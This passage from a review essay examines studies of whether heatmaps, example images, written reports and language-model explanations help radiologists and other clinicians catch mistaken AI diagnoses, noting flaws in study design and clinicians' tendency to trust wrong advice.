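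However, the radiologists always saw the heatmaps on their second reading. A radiologist reading an image again may remember it, read it faster, and notice a nodule they missed the first time. The paper reports no waiting period between the readings and no group that read the images twice without heatmaps. If a radiologist made 30 mistakes at first, 12 on a second reading without heatmaps, and 8 on a second reading with them, the heatmaps would account for 4 of the 22 corrections.

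The heatmaps may also have helped by showing radiologists the model's answer. The model was about 99% accurate on its own test set, so a radiologist who treated any distinct bright spot as "cancer" could have done very well without learning anything about the model's reasoning. Showing the model's answer alone might have helped just as much. The images may also have varied little, because the 912 images in the model's test set come from only 24 patients. If the radiologists read the same set, they saw many images of each patient.

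A review of the field, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), describes a study that did measure the effects of the AI's answer and the heatmap separately. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans in three steps. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The last increase was not significant. The steps followed one another here too, so practice may have raised the later scores, but even so the heatmap added only 0.8 percentage points.

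This study is among the more reliable ones. The review rated only eight of the studies it assessed, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

Some favourable results come from studies that included no wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports an improvement, but it used only cases where the AI's advice was correct. Anyone who accepted all of the advice would have got a perfect score, so the study cannot show whether the explanations also made people accept mistakes.

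### A small study of pneumothorax

In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed radiographs to seven radiology residents and one medical student. The study's AI was wrong on half of these radiographs, far more often than in normal use.

In the first part, participants diagnosed a radiograph and then saw four examples from the AI's training data: one correct and one incorrect diagnosis each of "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax". A program had picked the four so that a small model trained on them alone would give the new radiograph the same diagnosis as the AI. Participants also saw heatmaps for all five images. They then predicted the AI's diagnosis and were right on 6 of 8 radiographs on average. Someone who always expected the AI to be correct would have been right on 4.

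In the second part, they saw the AI's diagnosis and decided whether they would certify the AI for similar images. They certified it in 46 of 64 cases where it was right and 25 of 64 where it was wrong, so their trust was fairly appropriate. In 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications, they explained their decision by saying they agreed with the AI's diagnosis, so they had probably misread the radiograph themselves.

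Unlike Grad-CAM, these heatmaps are faithful by design, at least to the last step of the AI's diagnosis. The AI first gives every pixel a probability of belonging to a pneumothorax and then bases its diagnosis on those probabilities, which are exactly what the heatmap displays. The heatmap also nearly states the diagnosis, which makes the prediction task easier, much as the written reasons of Park and colleagues did.

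The study had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show how much they helped. Adding the four examples to the heatmaps made no reliable difference to certification. Some participants' comments are still encouraging, because they raised the kind of specific doubts that a good explanation should raise. They wrote that the AI had judged one part of the lung correctly and another wrongly, or that it did badly on patients who had had surgery.

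### What clinicians prefer

People's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them. After the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, participants on average ranked the AI with written reasons highest, although it misled them most often when it was wrong. They ranked the AI with heatmaps lowest, below the one with no explanation, and thought it was 17% less accurate than the one with written reasons, although the two were equally accurate by design.

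Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 people about a wider range of explanations. They describe the participants as physicians, but 15% were medical students. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

| Explanation | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
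| None | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Chatbot | 3.67 | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

The box with a report did best on all four measures. It is also the closest to how radiologists explain images to one another, by pointing to a region and saying what is there. The heatmap did worse than no explanation on everything except completeness. But ratings of heatmaps vary a lot between studies. The 2026 review describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for being understandable and trustworthy.

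Wagner and Schlippe deliberately showed participants wrong diagnoses half of the time, and report that 50% of participants trusted false diagnoses. Even with the box and report, participants' own diagnoses were wrong 32% of the time and partly wrong another 20%. Each type of explanation was shown with only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis, so a single difficult radiograph could make a type look bad.

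In one of their examples, the AI diagnoses atelectasis, but the report beside it describes a small pneumothorax and otherwise clear lungs. Comparing the two would give a doctor good reason to doubt the diagnosis, but a doctor who skimmed the report might only notice that it sounded professional.

### Explanations from language models

The chatbot's middling ratings are weak evidence about visual question answering, because participants read a conversation that the researchers had prepared and could not ask about whatever puzzled them in the radiograph. A prepared conversation is a report in another format that takes longer to read.

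Even the format of a fixed explanation can change how doctors use it. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which a large language model assisted radiologists. The radiologists diagnosed most accurately when the model explained its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow incorrect suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses instead, although such lists are familiar in medicine.

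The step-by-step result is more encouraging than the one for written reasons in *Fool Me Once?*. Several steps may give a radiologist more chances to find a mistake than a single sentence does, though this is a guess. In this experiment, too, the researchers chose the form of the explanation in advance. To test question-driven explanation, a trial would have to let doctors ask their own questions, include wrong diagnoses, and compare the results with those of doctors who saw only the diagnosis. It would also need to record the questions, because a doctor inclined to believe a diagnosis may ask only questions that confirm it.
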